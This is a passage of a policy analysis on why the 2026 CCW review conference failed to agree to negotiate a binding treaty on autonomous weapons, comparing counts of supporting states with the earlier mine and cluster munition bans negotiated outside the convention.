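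Russia's and America's resistance is also puzzling because they could have let other states write a protocol and then not joined it. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, and some parties to the convention stay out of individual protocols. In May 2026, the convention had 128 parties and its protocol on blinding lasers had 111. Russia and the United States may have feared that a new protocol would create pressure on them or influence customary law, but neither gave these reasons in its reported statements.

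### How many states wanted a treaty?

The number of supporters depends heavily on the wording of the question:

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 50 | States in an Irish-led call for a strict negotiating mandate, 22 October |
| More than 70 | States in favour of negotiating a legal instrument, in the ICRC's count |
| 98 | States supporting, or open to, negotiating a binding instrument, halfway through the conference |
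| More than 100 | States pushing for a new law, in the Guardian's report |
| 163 | Votes for a UN resolution urging negotiations on "an instrument", 29 October |

The first two figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays another Guardian report. Campaigners produced the count of 98. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, calls them all supporters, but Jurist's description includes states that were only open to the idea.

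The UN vote is the clearest sign that looser wording attracts more governments. The resolution, which did not specify a *binding* instrument, won 163 votes, with five against and nine abstentions. The comparison with the other figures is rough, since the UN has many more members than the CCW and the vote committed no government to act. Even so, a government could vote for "an instrument" without deciding whether it wanted a treaty. Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted no despite the looser wording.

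Several governments fall between the two camps. France and Germany joined the 50-state call in October, but the Guardian later listed both among the countries that resisted a binding law. According to Stanciuc, France wanted a "hybrid document" and Germany an "international instrument". Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye had also resisted binding rules. Careful wording might well win over some of these governments. Japan, for instance, said in 2024 that it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions, and that countries with advanced technology should take part. But under the consensus rule, winning over all of them would still not have been enough to reach agreement.

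### The bans on mines and cluster munitions

Governments have twice agreed stricter rules outside the CCW. In October 1996, months after the CCW's parties adopted their time limits on mines, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Delegations finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 states signed it that December.

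The 1997 convention forbids parties to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". It gives them four years to destroy their stocks and, unless they obtain an extension, ten to clear mined areas. During the Oslo talks, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, a long delay and a change to the definition that would have protected some of its mines. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign. China, India, Pakistan and Russia also did not join, although all five countries accept the CCW's looser mine protocol.

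The stricter ban now has about 160 states parties, compared with 107 for the CCW protocol, but the protocol's looser text attracted the major powers. Whether looser wording made agreement easier therefore depends on whether a treaty needs broad membership or the membership of particular militaries. The CCW's defenders argue that a treaty on autonomous weapons needs particular militaries.

Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over an area, and many don't explode until somebody disturbs them. The parallel with 2026 is close, because the CCW's Review Conference in November 2006 also failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, in that case on cluster munitions. Norway began a separate process in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. That took 15 months, the figure Docherty of Human Rights Watch gave the Guardian when she dismissed the American five-year plan.

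The drafters in Dublin won over hesitant governments partly by making the Convention on Cluster Munitions more precise. It does not cover a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. This exclusion let Germany and France keep artillery shells they owned, and both joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise define a precise exception for missile defence.

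The convention is vaguer about military cooperation with allies that have not joined. It lets parties take part in operations with them, which mattered to American allies, but parties have disagreed ever since about whether those allies may store cluster munitions on a party's territory. Australia's law exempts visiting forces that do so, while campaigners and some other parties consider such storage a violation. The ambiguity helped governments agree but also postponed a dispute. The treaty was probably still worth having because its core ban was clear.

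Softer wording can also lose support. From 2008 to 2011, the CCW's parties tried to write their own protocol on cluster munitions. The United States, which had rejected the ban adopted in Dublin in 2008, supported the effort. The last draft would have banned only munitions made before 1980 and let states wait up to 12 years to give up some others. Large militaries could accept it much more easily, but it failed because about 50 governments opposed it in November 2011, mostly because they thought it would legitimize weapons prohibited by that ban.

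These precedents show that many governments can agree quickly on strict, precise wording, but not that the wording was the reason they agreed, because the forum changed too. No single government could veto the texts in Oslo or Dublin, and the most reluctant militaries had largely stayed away. The subject was also simpler. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, and a complete ban avoids the question of when a person must be able to intervene, which a treaty that permits some autonomous weapons under human control has to settle.

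The bans have been less effective where the powers that stayed out matter most. Russia and Ukraine never joined the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, and both have used these weapons in their war. The United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the mine convention, citing the threat from Russia. A government may well accept a strict rule in peacetime, then reconsider when it feels threatened by a neighbour that never accepted the rule.

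Not all of the roughly 98 governments that wanted a binding instrument in November would join negotiations outside the convention either. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate at the preparatory meeting but warned in the same speech against moving the talks out of the convention.
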